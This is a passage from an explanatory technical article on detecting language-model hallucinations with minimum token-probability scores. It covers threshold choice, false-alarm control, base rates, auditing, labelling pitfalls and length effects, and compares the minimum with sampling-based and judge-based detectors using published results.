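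The full system reduced hallucination more than the separate tests of detection and repair would predict. Catching 86% of hallucinated sentences and repairing 57.6% of those would leave about 24% of all sentences hallucinated, and damage to correct sentences would raise the total to about 25%. The full system achieved 14.5%, even though its filter skipped some concepts.

A likely explanation is that each repair also improves the text that follows, as it did for Twila Shively. Varshney and colleagues found that a sentence was hallucinated more often when an earlier sentence in the same article was, and they conclude that one hallucination causes others. The pattern alone doesn't establish this, because a model with little information about a topic would make errors throughout the article even if no error led to another. The drop to 14.5% is better evidence that the earlier text matters, because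 the system changed that text and the later sentences improved by more than the separate tests would predict.

The main experiment doesn't show how much of this improvement came from the score. Varshney and colleagues don't report how the full system performs when it checks every concept, or how many errors remain in the articles if the model simply receives search results before it writes. A version without the filter might have left fewer errors, but it would have required more checks.

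The filter's clearest benefit is saving time. An average sentence contains about three concepts, and checking them all would mean writing, searching for and answering a separate question for each. Varshney timed the full procedure on 50 sentences and found that, even with the filter, it took 2.58 times as long as ordinary generation, or about 5.4 seconds per sentence instead of 2.1. He suggests that smaller models could do some of the steps with less computation.

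### Results on another model and on questions

Varshney and colleagues repeated the article test with Vicuna-13B, an open model, which carried out all the language steps itself. In a test of 50 sentences on ten topics, hallucinated sentences fell from 28 (56%) to nine (18%). The result shows that the procedure can work with a second model, but the sample is too small to estimate the benefit precisely.

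They also tested the system on 50 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require combining facts. For one question, the model had to identify the mortgage company that Dan Gilbert founded, Quicken Loans, and then the city where it has its headquarters, Detroit. The model wrote each answer one step at a time, and the system checked and repaired the low-probability concepts in each step.

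GPT-3.5 got 54% of these questions wrong without help and 50% wrong when its prompt included worked examples. It got 38% wrong when given the results of one web search on the question, and 26% wrong with the full system. The comparison with a single search is the most useful because it tests whether checking each step improves on retrieval alone. It did here, but the difference was six questions out of 50.

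Varshney and colleagues also tested 50 questions with false premises, such as why golf balls are bigger than basketballs. They chose questions that GPT-3.5 had answered incorrectly, so its starting error rate was 100%. Adding search results to the prompt lowered the rate to 76%, and their method lowered it to 24%.

The false-premise result is evidence for retrieval and rewriting, not for the minimum-probability score, because the system did not use token probabilities to choose what to check. It ran a search for every question and asked the model whether the question's assumptions were correct. If the model answered no, it rewrote the question before answering it. For example, a question about Mars having three moons became one about its two moons.

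The rewriting sometimes replaced one false premise with another. For example, a question about why Bangladesh has the world's highest population became one about why it has the highest population growth rate, which is also false. The researchers also tested a matching set of questions with true premises, and the system reworded six of them without changing their meaning.

### Concepts that the system never checks

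Varshney and colleagues caution that a low score "in no way provides a guarantee" that a concept is hallucinated. Their system allows for this by searching for evidence before it changes anything. As in FLARE, a false alarm usually leads only to an extra search, although the search can also lead the system to reject a correct concept.

A hallucinated concept that scores above the threshold has no such safeguard. If every token of "Jupiter, Florida" had a probability above 0.55, the system would not write a question about Mahler's birthplace or search for it. The false sentence would go into the prompt unchanged, and the model would build the rest of the article on it. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) describes missing confident errors like this one as a common failure of uncertainty-based detection.

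Some of the hallucinated sentences left in the final articles may have contained errors of this kind. In others, the search may have missed the error or the repair may have failed. Varshney and colleagues do not separate these causes, so we can't use the 14.5% to estimate how often the score missed a confident error.

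## Setting a threshold and measuring what it catches

The best threshold for the minimum-probability score depends on the model, the task and how the score is computed. Varshney's threshold of 0.55 applied to concepts in articles written by a GPT-3.5 model, so it may not suit a newer model that answers customers' questions. It is better to choose a threshold using outputs from one's own system and then measure how many errors it misses.

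### Choosing a threshold

The procedure has six steps:

1. Collect a random sample of outputs to real requests, all from the same model with the same prompt and settings, and save their token probabilities.
2. Have someone label each output as correct or hallucinated without seeing its score.
3. Set part of the sample aside for testing.
4. On the rest, compute precision and recall at every possible threshold and plot them.
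5. Decide how many false alarms one miss is worth, and pick the threshold with the lowest total cost.
6. Apply that threshold to the outputs set aside, and report the precision and recall there.

The ten invented outputs from the earlier table can illustrate the fifth step. The last two columns give the total in false alarms, counting each miss as three false alarms in one column and five in the other.

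| Threshold | Misses | False alarms | Cost if a miss counts as 3 | Cost if a miss counts as 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0 | 9 | 15 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 11 |
| 0.40 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

If a miss counts as three false alarms, 0.40 is the best threshold. If it counts as five, the best is 0.95, which flags every output, so the detector is useless and someone might as well check everything. The best threshold changes when a miss counts as four, because raising it from 0.40 to 0.95 catches one more error and adds four false alarms.

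The same reasoning gives a general rule. Let m be the cost of a miss and a the cost of a false alarm. In a group of outputs of which a share p is wrong, flagging saves p × m per output and costs (1 − p) × a. Flagging the group is worthwhile when:

p > a / (a + m)

If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the limit is 20%, which equals the share of errors among outputs 6 to 10 in the invented example.

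The harm from a false alarm depends on what the system does with a flag. In FLARE, a false alarm usually triggers one extra search, which favours a high threshold. If the system blocks flagged answers, each false alarm deprives a user of a correct one. Bouchard and Chauhan also advise weighing false alarms against missed errors, but for their benchmark they chose the threshold with the highest F1. This is a reasonable default when nobody knows how harmful each kind of mistake is, though its trade-off may not suit the user.

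The threshold that performs best on one sample partly fits that sample's random variation, so it needs to be tested on fresh data. Bouchard and Chauhan divided each set of answers into five parts, chose the threshold on four, and measured F1 on the fifth. They repeated this until each part had served as the test set, then averaged the results.

The test set also needs enough errors to estimate recall precisely. If 5% of outputs are wrong, a test set of 400 contains about 20 errors. Catching 14 of them gives a recall of 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 88%. With the same recall on 2,000 outputs and 100 errors, the interval would narrow to between 60% and 79%.

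### Limiting the false-alarm rate

Some users can't quantify the harm of a missed hallucination but know how many false alarms they can tolerate. They can choose the threshold to limit the false-alarm rate, which is the share of correct outputs that the detector flags. This requires only a set of correct outputs, called a calibration set.

Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, treat each new case as a statistical test. They start from the assumption that the model is not hallucinating and calculate how unusual the score would be if that were true. The result is a conformal p-value:

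p-value = (1 + number of calibration cases at least as suspicious) / (1 + size of the calibration set)

For the minimum-probability score, an output is "at least as suspicious" as another if its minimum is as low or lower. Suppose a new output has a minimum of 0.08, and 49 of 999 correct outputs have a minimum of 0.08 or less. The p-value is (49 + 1) / (999 + 1), or 0.05. To limit false alarms to 10%, the detector flags every output with a p-value of 0.10 or less, including this one. With a single score, this is the same as setting the threshold near the 10th percentile of correct outputs' scores.

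The limit on false alarms holds on average, but an unlucky calibration set can give a threshold that is too high. With 999 correct outputs for calibration and a target of 10%, the actual false-alarm rate would usually lie between 8% and 12%. With 99, it could easily be from 5% to 16%.

Combining several scores requires stricter limits. If a detector flagged an output whenever any of four scores had a p-value of 0.10 or less, it could flag up to 40% of correct outputs. Li and colleagues instead sort the p-values from smallest to largest, compare each with its own limit, and flag the output if any p-value is within its limit. For four scores and a target of 10%, the limits are about 0.012, 0.024, 0.036 and 0.048. The detector would flag an output with p-values of 0.020, 0.022, 0.30 and 0.60 because the second-smallest, 0.022, is below 0.024. The method also tightens all four limits slightly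 to allow for chance variation in the calibration set.

Li and colleagues tested this on four open models, using four scores that measure how much 20 sampled answers to a question differ. They did not include minimum token probability. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, the combined scores caught 82% to 91% of the hallucination cases on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 57% to 71% on CoQA, a set of questions about passages. Other options sometimes did better, but the combination avoided the worst failures. For example, a score based only on shared wording did best on CoQA for two models but caught only 30% to 57% of the cases on TriviaQA.

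These results don't test the mathematical guarantee, because Li and colleagues adjusted the limits by experiment until the false-alarm rate was 10%. They also acknowledge that their usual calibration set of 1,000 cases was too small for a strong guarantee.

The guarantee also requires new outputs to resemble the calibration set. If half the calibration cases are easy questions and half are hard, a threshold might flag 3% of correct answers to the easy questions and 17% of correct answers to the hard ones. The overall rate would be 10%, but it would rise towards 17% if users began asking mostly hard questions.

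### What the base rate does to precision

A limit on the false-alarm rate does not by itself make flags reliable, because precision also depends on the base rate:

precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

The table applies this to a detector with a recall of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 40%, used on 10,000 outputs.

| Base rate | Errors flagged | Correct outputs flagged | Precision | Share of unflagged outputs that are wrong |
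|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47.5% | 3,325 | 2,100 | 61% | 31% |
| 20% | 1,400 | 3,200 | 30% | 11% |
| 5% | 350 | 3,800 | 8% | 2.6% |
| 1% | 70 | 3,960 | 2% | 0.5% |

The top row uses the base rate that Varshney and colleagues found in their articles. At that rate, about three of every five flagged outputs would contain an error. If the same detector monitored a model that is wrong 5% of the time, about one in twelve flagged outputs would. To reach 50% precision at the 5% base rate without losing recall, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 40% to under 4%.

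Base rates in published tests vary at least this much. In *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?*, Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard (2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 6% of HotpotQA questions incorrectly, while GPT-4o mini answered 92% of the short factual questions in SimpleQA incorrectly. A detector that flagged all of GPT-4o mini's SimpleQA answers would have a precision of 92%.

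The last column of the table can also mislead. At a base rate of 5%, the detector misses 150 of the 500 errors, yet only 2.6% of unflagged outputs are wrong. That figure is low largely because only 5% of all outputs are wrong to begin with.

### Auditing the outputs that passed

People who use a detector usually check only the outputs it flags. This measures its precision but not its recall, because they don't count the errors it missed. Checking a random sample of unflagged outputs as well lets them estimate recall.

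Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs and flags 1,000, of which 240 turn out to be wrong. Reviewers then check 300 of the 9,000 unflagged outputs and find 12 errors, or 4%. The calculation is:

missed errors ≈ 9,000 × 12/300 = 360

recall ≈ 240 / (240 + 360) = 40%

Flagged outputs contain less than half of the errors, even though they are six times as likely to be wrong as unflagged ones. This estimate is rough because it is based on 12 errors. The 95% confidence interval for the error rate among unflagged outputs is about 2.3% to 6.9% (by Wilson's method, which suits small proportions), which implies 207 to 617 missed errors and a recall of 28% to 54%. Checking 1,200 outputs and finding 48 errors would narrow the range for recall to 34% to 47%.

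Even if all 300 sampled outputs were correct, an error rate of up to about 1% would remain plausible. There could then be 90 missed errors among the 9,000, and recall could be as low as 73%.

Reviewers can also divide the unflagged outputs by score to see how many errors score far above the threshold, but they must then weight the results by group size. Suppose 2,000 unflagged outputs score just above the threshold and 7,000 score much higher. Reviewers check 150 from each group and find 12 errors near the threshold and three among the high scores. The estimate is 160 missed errors in the smaller group and 140 in the larger, or 300 in total. Pooling the 15 errors in 300 checks would give 450, because outputs near the threshold are overrepresented in the sample.

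The reviewers should not know which outputs the detector flagged, since they may look harder for errors in those. They also need outside evidence for every claim, because an error that the model wrote with high probability may well sound right to a reader.

### How the minimum compares with other scores

Bouchard and Chauhan completed the final version of their comparison of detectors in November 2025, but the F1 figures below come from the April version. They cover Gemini 1.0 Pro on the four benchmarks where the minimum beat the geometric mean. The sampling scores compare an answer with 15 more answers to the same question. The judging scores come from asking a model whether the answer is correct.

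| Benchmark | Minimum | Best sampling score | Best judging score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSQA (multiple choice) | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| AI2-ARC (multiple choice) | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| NQ-Open (factual questions) | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| PopQA (factual questions) | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.42 |

The minimum token probability came close to the best sampling score on three of the four datasets, without requiring extra generated answers. On the two arithmetic datasets, even the geometric mean was below the best sampling score, with 0.51 against 0.58 on GSM8K and 0.86 against 0.89 on SVAMP.

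Bouchard and Chauhan's F1 scores treat correct answers, not errors, as the cases to find, so recall is the share of correct answers that pass the detector. On NQ-Open, minimum token probability had a precision and a recall of 0.56, and the model was right 28% of the time. Out of 1,000 answers, about 157 of the 280 correct ones would pass, along with 123 wrong ones. The detector therefore caught about 83% of the errors but also flagged 44% of the correct answers.

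This way of counting also gives a high F1 when a model is usually right. If 90% of answers were correct, a detector that never flagged anything would have an F1 of 0.95. The 0.93 on AI2-ARC is therefore weak evidence that minimum token probability detects errors there.

AUROC avoids this problem, and Chauhan and colleagues report it for newer models. They used 1,000 questions from each of five benchmarks and about 1,050 programming problems from LiveCodeBench. BigMath and OpenR1-Math contain mathematics problems, and DROP tests reading comprehension. Each cell gives the AUROC of the minimum token probability, with the AUROC of the best single score in brackets.

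| Task | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigMath | 0.74 (0.86) | 0.72 (0.82) | 0.82 (0.84) | 0.55 (0.85) |
| OpenR1-Math | 0.67 (0.86) | 0.61 (0.83) | 0.81 (0.81) | 0.67 (0.74) |
| DROP | 0.68 (0.70) | 0.69 (0.69) | 0.67 (0.71) | 0.62 (0.65) |
| HotpotQA | 0.77 (0.82) | 0.73 (0.81) | 0.70 (0.74) | 0.73 (0.76) |
| SimpleQA | 0.60 (0.82) | 0.54 (0.85) | 0.80 (0.84) | 0.71 (0.78) |
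| LiveCodeBench | 0.77 (0.87) | 0.76 (0.84) | 0.71 (0.86) | 0.74 (0.86) |

Across the 24 combinations, the minimum token probability averages 0.70, while the best single score for each combination averages 0.80. This comparison is a little unfair to the minimum because the best score varies between combinations and couldn't have been known in advance. Still, the minimum matches the best score in only two combinations, and its performance depends heavily on the model. On SimpleQA, it is a fairly good detector for GPT-4o but almost useless for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

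For Gemini 2.5 Pro on SimpleQA, all six scores based on the token probabilities of a single answer had an AUROC of 0.54 and a calibration error of 46 points, so switching formulas would not have helped. Since the model was right 54% of the time, the calibration error suggests that it gave nearly every answer a probability close to 1. But comparing sampled answers worked well, so the answers must have varied. This may be because the model reasons before it answers. Once its reasoning has arrived at a name, the model is almost certain to write that name, but it may arrive at a different one on a new attempt.

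For GPT-4o mini on BigMath, by contrast, the formula made a large difference. The minimum token probability had an AUROC of 0.55, the geometric mean 0.79 and average entropy 0.85. Counting exact matches among sampled answers also did badly, at 0.53. Perhaps the model wrote the same result in several formats, which would lower both the minimum and the number of exact matches without making the answer wrong.

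### How labels distort the results

All these figures depend on the labels, and a poor labelling method can make a detector look better or worse than it is. One quick method counts the words that an output shares with a reference answer. Li and colleagues did this with ROUGE-L, which finds the longest series of words shared by two texts, in the same order but not necessarily side by side, and compares its length with the lengths of both texts. They counted an answer as hallucinated if its ROUGE-L was 0.3 or lower.

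Suppose the reference answer is "Canberra" and the model writes "The capital city of Australia is Canberra". ROUGE-L in its usual form, which balances precision and recall, is 0.25, so the correct answer counts as hallucinated. With a one-word reference, this happens to every correct answer of six words or more. Conversely, if the reference is "Canberra is the capital of Australia", the wrong answer "Sydney is the capital of Australia" shares five of its six words, scores 0.83 and counts as correct.

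Labeling mistakes can make the minimum-probability score look more accurate than it is. Grading by word overlap with a reference answer tends to mark long answers as wrong, and the minimum probability tends to fall as answers get longer. Flagging a long answer that is true would then count as a correct detection.

The labels in Li and colleagues' experiments probably also favoured the scores they tested. They labelled whole questions rather than individual answers, and counted a question as free of hallucination only if at least 18 of 20 sampled answers passed. A question the model gets right 17 times out of 20 therefore counts as a hallucination case. All their scores measure disagreement among the same 20 answers, so a mix of passing and failing answers affects both the label and the score. Li and colleagues acknowledge that ROUGE-L can miss rephrased answers and suggest a judging model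 as an alternative.

Embedding similarity handles rephrasing better. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. But a sentence that says Rick Mahler was born in 1935 is very close in meaning to one that gives the correct year, 1953, so a labelling method based on similarity could easily label both as correct.

Chauhan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash compare the facts in each short answer with those in the reference, and two people independently labelled 400 of the answers. Gemini agreed with one person on 98.8% and the other on 96.2%, while the two people agreed with each other on 97.5%. Gemini showed no sign of favouring its own answers over GPT-4o's. The two people agreed on all 80 answers from SimpleQA but disagreed on six of the 80 from HotpotQA, possibly because some reference answers there are ambiguous.

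The results also depend on how a study treats claims that nobody can verify. Varshney and colleagues counted them as hallucinated. Excluding them would have changed both the base rate and the precision of the same detector on the same articles.

Even a small rate of labelling errors matters when hallucinations are rare. Suppose a model makes 60 errors in 1,000 answers, and the labeller finds them all but also marks 4% of the 940 correct answers as wrong. That adds about 38 false labels, so nearly 40% of the answers labelled as hallucinations are correct. If those 38 are a random selection of the correct answers, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 will score about 0.68. Rechecking the 98 answers marked as wrong would fix most of this, with a tenth of the work of relabelling the whole set.

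## False alarms: low probability without an error

Better labels make a test of the detector more accurate, but the detector still flags some correct passages. A token can be improbable for reasons unrelated to error, and one such token is enough to bring the passage's minimum below the threshold.

### How a correct statement gets a low score

A model splits probability among different wordings of the same fact, as with "Paris" and "It's Paris". In a sentence about smoking and lung cancer, it might give "increases" 0.45, "raises" 0.40 and other verbs with the same meaning 0.13 (invented figures). If it writes "increases", the minimum token probability is at most 0.45, even though verbs that make the same claim have 98% of the probability.

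A model can give a rare name a low probability even when the name is correct. The capital of Palau is Ngerulmud, which few texts mention, while Koror, the capital until 2006, is much better known. A model might give the first token of "Ngerulmud" a probability of 0.40 and the first token of "Koror" 0.35. The low score reflects real uncertainty between the two names, so it is reasonable to check the answer even though it is correct.

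Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why Don't You Know?* that if a question has N equally good answers and the model spreads its probability evenly over them, each gets 1/N. One of their questions asks for one of the two main factions in the English Civil War. A model that knows both might give "Royalists" and "Parliamentarians" 0.5 each, and either answer would fall below Varshney's threshold of 0.55. With ten equally likely answers, each would have a probability of 0.1.

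A model can also begin or continue a sentence in many ways. After the opening of a biography, the next sentence might turn to the subject's childhood, career or family, and perhaps no first word has a probability above 0.2. Li, Dayanik and colleagues (2024), in *HALLUCANA*, argue that entropy cannot detect hallucinations in long texts because it reflects both uncertainty about facts and the choice of what to discuss. That choice also lowers the minimum token probability, which helps explain why the minimum did only somewhat better than guessing on Varshney and colleagues' articles.

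### Informative words are improbable even when correct

*SH2* (Kai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used Llama 2 to compute the probability of each word in 1,000 news articles, then looked at the least probable 1% to 10%. Nouns, names, adjectives and adverbs were heavily concentrated in this group, and prepositions and conjunctions much less so. For example, the articles contained 60 times as many prepositions as superlative adjectives such as "largest", but the least probable 1% of words contained only ten times as many.

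The articles came from CNN and the Daily Mail, so Llama 2 had not hallucinated the improbable words. They were hard to predict, often because they conveyed the news. Kai and colleagues use such words to make models more truthful, by repeating the input's least probable words in the prompt and adjusting decoding to give them more influence. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, this raised an early Llama model's share of truthful answers from 31% to 65%.

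A detector that counts only concepts therefore ignores many harmless words but keeps those most likely to have low probability even when they are correct. *HalluEntity* (Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues, 2025) measured how well token-level scores separate correct phrases from false ones. Its dataset contains 157 biographies written by GPT-3.5, divided into 18,785 short, labelled units. The paper calls these units entities, although many are ordinary words. About 15% were hallucinated.

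The 2025 preprint *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?* reports results with Llama 3 8B as the scoring model. The table shows precision and recall at the threshold with the highest F1. The last column follows from those figures and the 15% base rate.

| Score | AUROC | Precision | Recall | Correct entities flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.74 | 59% |
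| Entropy | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.86 | 74% |
| SAR | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.51 | 26% |
| Focus | 0.78 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 19% |

Likelihood is the average negative log-probability of an entity's tokens. It is close to the minimum-probability score here because entities average only 1.6 words. In a typical biography of 120 entities, likelihood would flag about 13 of the 18 false ones, but also about 60 of the 102 correct ones.

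Part of this over-flagging comes from the choice of threshold. Flagging every entity would give an F1 of 0.26, and the best likelihood threshold reaches only 0.29, so choosing the threshold by F1 tends to flag most of the text. But the AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, is 0.57, barely better than guessing. Llama 3 was scoring text written by GPT-3.5, so some false alarms may reflect differences in style between the two models. The results don't show how well GPT-3.5's own probabilities would have worked.

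SAR gives more weight to tokens whose removal changes the meaning of the sentence. Focus, a method by Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, scores only keywords and carries their uncertainty over to later words. Much of Focus's advantage may come from ignoring words such as "is" and "to", which are rarely false. It still flagged many correct named entities.

Yeh and colleagues attribute some of these false alarms to lists whose items can come in any order. In one biography, the model wrote that the actress Taral Hicks had appeared in *A Bronx Tale*, *Just Cause* and *Belly*. All three titles were correct, but the model could have listed any of them first, so its probability was spread over several possible next words.

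A word's position also matters. In the first six words of a sentence, 9% were hallucinated, compared with 36% in the last six. Likelihood showed the opposite pattern, with most false alarms at the start of sentences and most misses at the end. A larger scoring model rarely helped.

A newer detector, *Enoki* (2026), verifies extracted facts instead of using token probabilities. Its AUROC on the same benchmark was 0.80, slightly above that of Focus. The gap was larger in area under the precision-recall curve, which was 0.55 for *Enoki*, 0.40 for Focus and 0.17 for likelihood. The improvement is therefore mostly in precision, which false alarms lower the most.

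### Many valid answers or too little knowledge

A low probability can mean that the model has learned several correct answers or that it hasn't learned any. Goloburda and colleagues tested how much this ambiguity makes existing uncertainty scores less reliable. They wrote 539 questions with one right answer and 539 related questions with several, then tested five models on them. For each score, they discarded the most uncertain answers first and measured how much the accuracy of the rest improved. On their scale, 0 means no better than discarding at random and 1 means a perfect ranking.

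The probability of the whole answer scored 0.58 on questions with one right answer and 0.42 on questions with several. Semantic entropy fell from 0.59 to 0.43, and all 14 other scores fell too. The models were about equally accurate on both sets, so harder questions don't explain the drop. Goloburda and colleagues did not test minimum token probability or models that reason before answering.

Abbasi Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues separate the two cases by repeating the question with an earlier answer in the prompt (*To Believe or Not to Believe Your LLM*, 2024). The earlier answer should have little effect if the model has learned the subject, but otherwise the model may copy it.

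In one demonstration, the prompt repeatedly stated that the capital of the UK is Paris. Even after 100 repetitions, the probability of "London" relative to "Paris" was still about 96%. For the national instrument of Ireland, the model initially gave the correct answer, "the harp", a probability of 94% and "uilleann pipes" 6%. After several repetitions of the wrong answer, the probability of "the harp" fell almost to zero. For a yellow fruit, the model gave "banana" 72% and "lemon" 28%, and "banana" kept a fairly high probability when the prompt repeated "lemon".

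Their score turns this into a number. The model answers once, then answers again with its first answer in the prompt. The score is the mutual information between the two answers, which measures how much the second depends on the first:

mutual information = sum over all pairs of p(a, b) × ln[p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b))]

Here p(a, b) is the probability of giving answer a and then answer b, p(a) is the probability that the first answer is a, and p(b) is the probability that the second answer is b.

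Suppose a model names a banana 70% of the time and a lemon 30%, whatever its first answer was. Then p(a, b) always equals p(a) × p(b), every logarithm is zero, and so is the mutual information. Now suppose that a model is guessing between two instruments with the same 70% and 30%, but always repeats its first answer. The only possible pairs are two identical answers, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the mutual information is:

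0.7 × ln(0.7 / 0.49) + 0.3 × ln(0.3 / 0.09) = 0.61

The first answer has the same probabilities in both cases, so the minimum-probability score cannot separate them, but mutual information can.

Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues tested the mutual information method with Gemini 1.0 Pro, using ten pairs of answers per question. On TriviaQA and AmbigQA, where most questions have one right answer, it did about as well as semantic entropy, and both beat the probability of the model's greedy answer. They then mixed these questions with 842 others that asked for an example of a category and drew varied answers. The model almost never got these wrong. With a threshold set to limit errors, semantic entropy rejected nearly all the answers to questions with highly varied responses, while mutual information accepted far more of them and let through few mistakes.

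The mixture was designed to expose this weakness, so the benefit would be smaller where most questions have one answer. The method also needs 20 generated answers per question, so it loses the main advantage of the minimum-probability score. A high mutual information can suggest an error, but a low one can't rule an error out, because a model that always gives the same wrong answer has a mutual information of zero.

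### Why longer texts raise more false alarms

The all-token minimum falls as texts get longer, and a simple formula gives the effect on false alarms. Let q be the probability that a correct token falls below the threshold, and suppose that tokens are independent. All T tokens of a correct text pass with probability (1 − q)^T, so the detector flags the text with probability:

1 − (1 − q)^T

If each correct token has a probability q = 0.01 of falling below the threshold, the detector flags 18% of correct 20-token texts and 87% of correct 200-token texts. Limiting false alarms to 10% at 200 tokens would require a threshold so low that only about one correct token in 1,900 fell below it.

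A flag is also less informative for longer texts. Suppose a text contains one false token, which falls below the threshold 70% of the time. At 20 tokens, the detector flags 75% of such texts and 18% of correct ones. At 200 tokens, it flags 96% and 87%, so a flag is only weak evidence of an error. Scoring short sliding windows separately would at least show where the low token is.

Real tokens are not independent, but some kinds of dependence affect the false-alarm rate more than others. Many tokens, like "Biden" after "Joe", are almost certain given the token before, and this has little effect on the rate. Suppose a 200-token text has only 50 real choices, each with an independent 4% chance of falling below the threshold, and the other 150 tokens never do. The average is still 1% per token, and the detector still flags 87% of correct texts.

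The result changes when low-probability tokens are concentrated in certain texts. Suppose the half of all correct texts that covered obscure subjects had q = 0.02 and the other half had q = 0. The average would still be 1%, but the detector would flag only 49% of correct 200-token texts. It would flag almost every text on an obscure subject and none of the others.

Restricting the score to concepts reduces the number of tokens it covers but probably raises q. Suppose a 200-token answer has ten sentences, with three concepts per sentence and two tokens per concept. The score then covers 60 tokens instead of 200. If q stayed at 0.01, the false-alarm rate would fall from 87% to 45%. But low-probability tokens are concentrated in informative words, so concepts could plausibly contain three-quarters of them. In that case q would be 0.025 and the rate would be 78%.

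Averaging doesn't remove the effect of length either. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect on translation, summarisation and arithmetic with Llama 3.1 8B. Uncertainty based on the probability of the whole output rose with length, as expected. Average entropy and perplexity, which is based on the average log-probability per token, fell with length, although both were meant to correct for it. Translation quality mostly showed no significant trend with length, so for translation the trends in uncertainty were bias.

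Vashurin and colleagues correct this by fitting a straight line that predicts the uncertainty score from the length, then subtracting the prediction:

corrected score = score − (slope × length + intercept)

The same idea could apply to Max(−log p), the logarithmic form of the minimum. Suppose, for illustration, that its typical value is 2.0 for 50-token answers and 3.5 for 200-token answers. A minimum probability of 0.05 gives a score of 3.0, which is 1.0 above normal for the short answer but 0.5 below normal for the long one, so only the short answer looks suspicious. A curve may fit the relationship between the minimum and answer length better than a straight line, because each additional token is less likely than the last to set a new minimum.

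The correction can also remove useful information, since long answers sometimes do contain more errors. On the arithmetic problems, accuracy fell as answers got longer. For such tasks, Vashurin and colleagues estimate how quality changes with length and add that part of the trend back. This requires labelled examples, unlike correcting translation scores.

Labels based on word overlap can hide the problem. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) compared eight uncertainty scores under seven ways of labelling answers. When they labelled by shared words or embedding similarity, answer length alone was a competitive error detector. When another language model judged the answers, length ranked last. On 450 answers, the judging models also agreed with people more closely than the other labelling methods did.

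### When a check follows the flag

False alarms may matter little if a validation step follows, because each usually leads only to an extra search. The number of extra searches depends on what the system checks after a flag. With q = 0.01, a correct 200-token answer contains two low-probability tokens on average. If 1.5 of these are in concepts, as in the example above, checking only the flagged concepts adds about 1.5 searches per answer. If any low-probability concept token instead made the system check all 30 concepts, it would run about 23 searches per answer on average, because 78% of correct answers would contain such a token.

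A higher threshold could remove most of the saving even when the system checks concepts separately. If 59% of correct concepts fell below the threshold, as 59% of correct entities did in the likelihood test, the system would run about 18 searches for a correct answer, compared with 30 without a filter. Running the searches in parallel would shorten the wait but not reduce their number.

Validation can also introduce errors. At the error rates Varshney and colleagues measured for web search and repair, 1.5 unnecessary checks per answer would add about one error per 70 answers. This is a small drawback if the checks remove many existing errors.

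The system checks the lowest-scoring terms first and stops at the first failure, so a false alarm can leave a real error unchecked. If a rare but correct name has the lowest score and the search wrongly rejects it, the system rewrites the sentence without checking a false date that scored slightly higher.

The reply is weakest when a person has to do the checking. A reader who sees flags on 87% of correct long answers will probably start to ignore them, including the flags on wrong answers.

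## Misses: wrong answers given with high probability

The minimum-probability score misses every false answer in which all the tokens are probable. Each miss leaves a false statement unflagged, whereas a false alarm wastes effort.

### The limit on recall

Suppose a model writes "The capital of France is Paris" and "The capital of Australia is Sydney", and the lowest token probability is 0.97 in both sentences. The detector uses only that number, so it flags both sentences or neither. A threshold of 0.98 would flag the error about Australia, but it would also flag every correct sentence that scores below 0.98.

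The same reasoning applies to confident errors in general:

1. The score depends only on the probabilities that the model assigns to tokens.
2. On some questions, the model gives most of the probability to a false answer.
3. That answer scores as high as many correct answers do.
4. A threshold low enough to let most correct answers pass therefore lets this false answer pass too.

The first step is true by definition, and the last follows from the others. The steps in between are empirical claims, and the argument's practical importance depends on how many wrong answers have a minimum token probability this high.

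Recall can't exceed the share of errors that score below the threshold. Even if reviewers check every flagged output and correct every error among them, some errors remain:

errors left = base rate × share of errors above the threshold

If 10% of outputs are wrong and a quarter of those errors score above the threshold, 2.5% of outputs stay wrong. Better reviewers or a better search engine would not reduce this figure, because they are only used to check outputs that score below the threshold.

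In 10,000 outputs, that leaves 250 errors undetected. If 80% of the 9,000 correct outputs also pass, 7,450 outputs pass in total and 3.4% of them are wrong. The error rate was 10% before the check, so a pass is some evidence that an output is correct. But for a user who needs an error rate below 1%, even careful checking of only the flagged outputs isn't enough.

### How a false answer becomes probable

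Training on text that repeats a falsehood teaches a model to give that falsehood a high probability. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied this effect in *Delusions of Large Language Models*. They call an error a delusion if the model's confidence in it exceeds its average confidence in correct answers. They controlled what the models learned by training them on questions about fictional entities, with wrong answers mixed in.

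Delusions became more common as the share of wrong answers grew, and they increased faster when those answers agreed with one another. This makes sense because repeating one wrong answer concentrates probability on it.

Some delusions (wrong answers given with high confidence) appeared even when the training data contained no deliberately wrong answers. For each one, the training data contained an average of 27 examples with similar questions and the same answer, so the model may have learned to give the answer to a similar question. Xu and colleagues removed the examples most similar to these errors and retrained the model. Its error rate fell from 6.8% to 3.8%, and the share of errors that were delusions fell from 9.9% to 3.8%.

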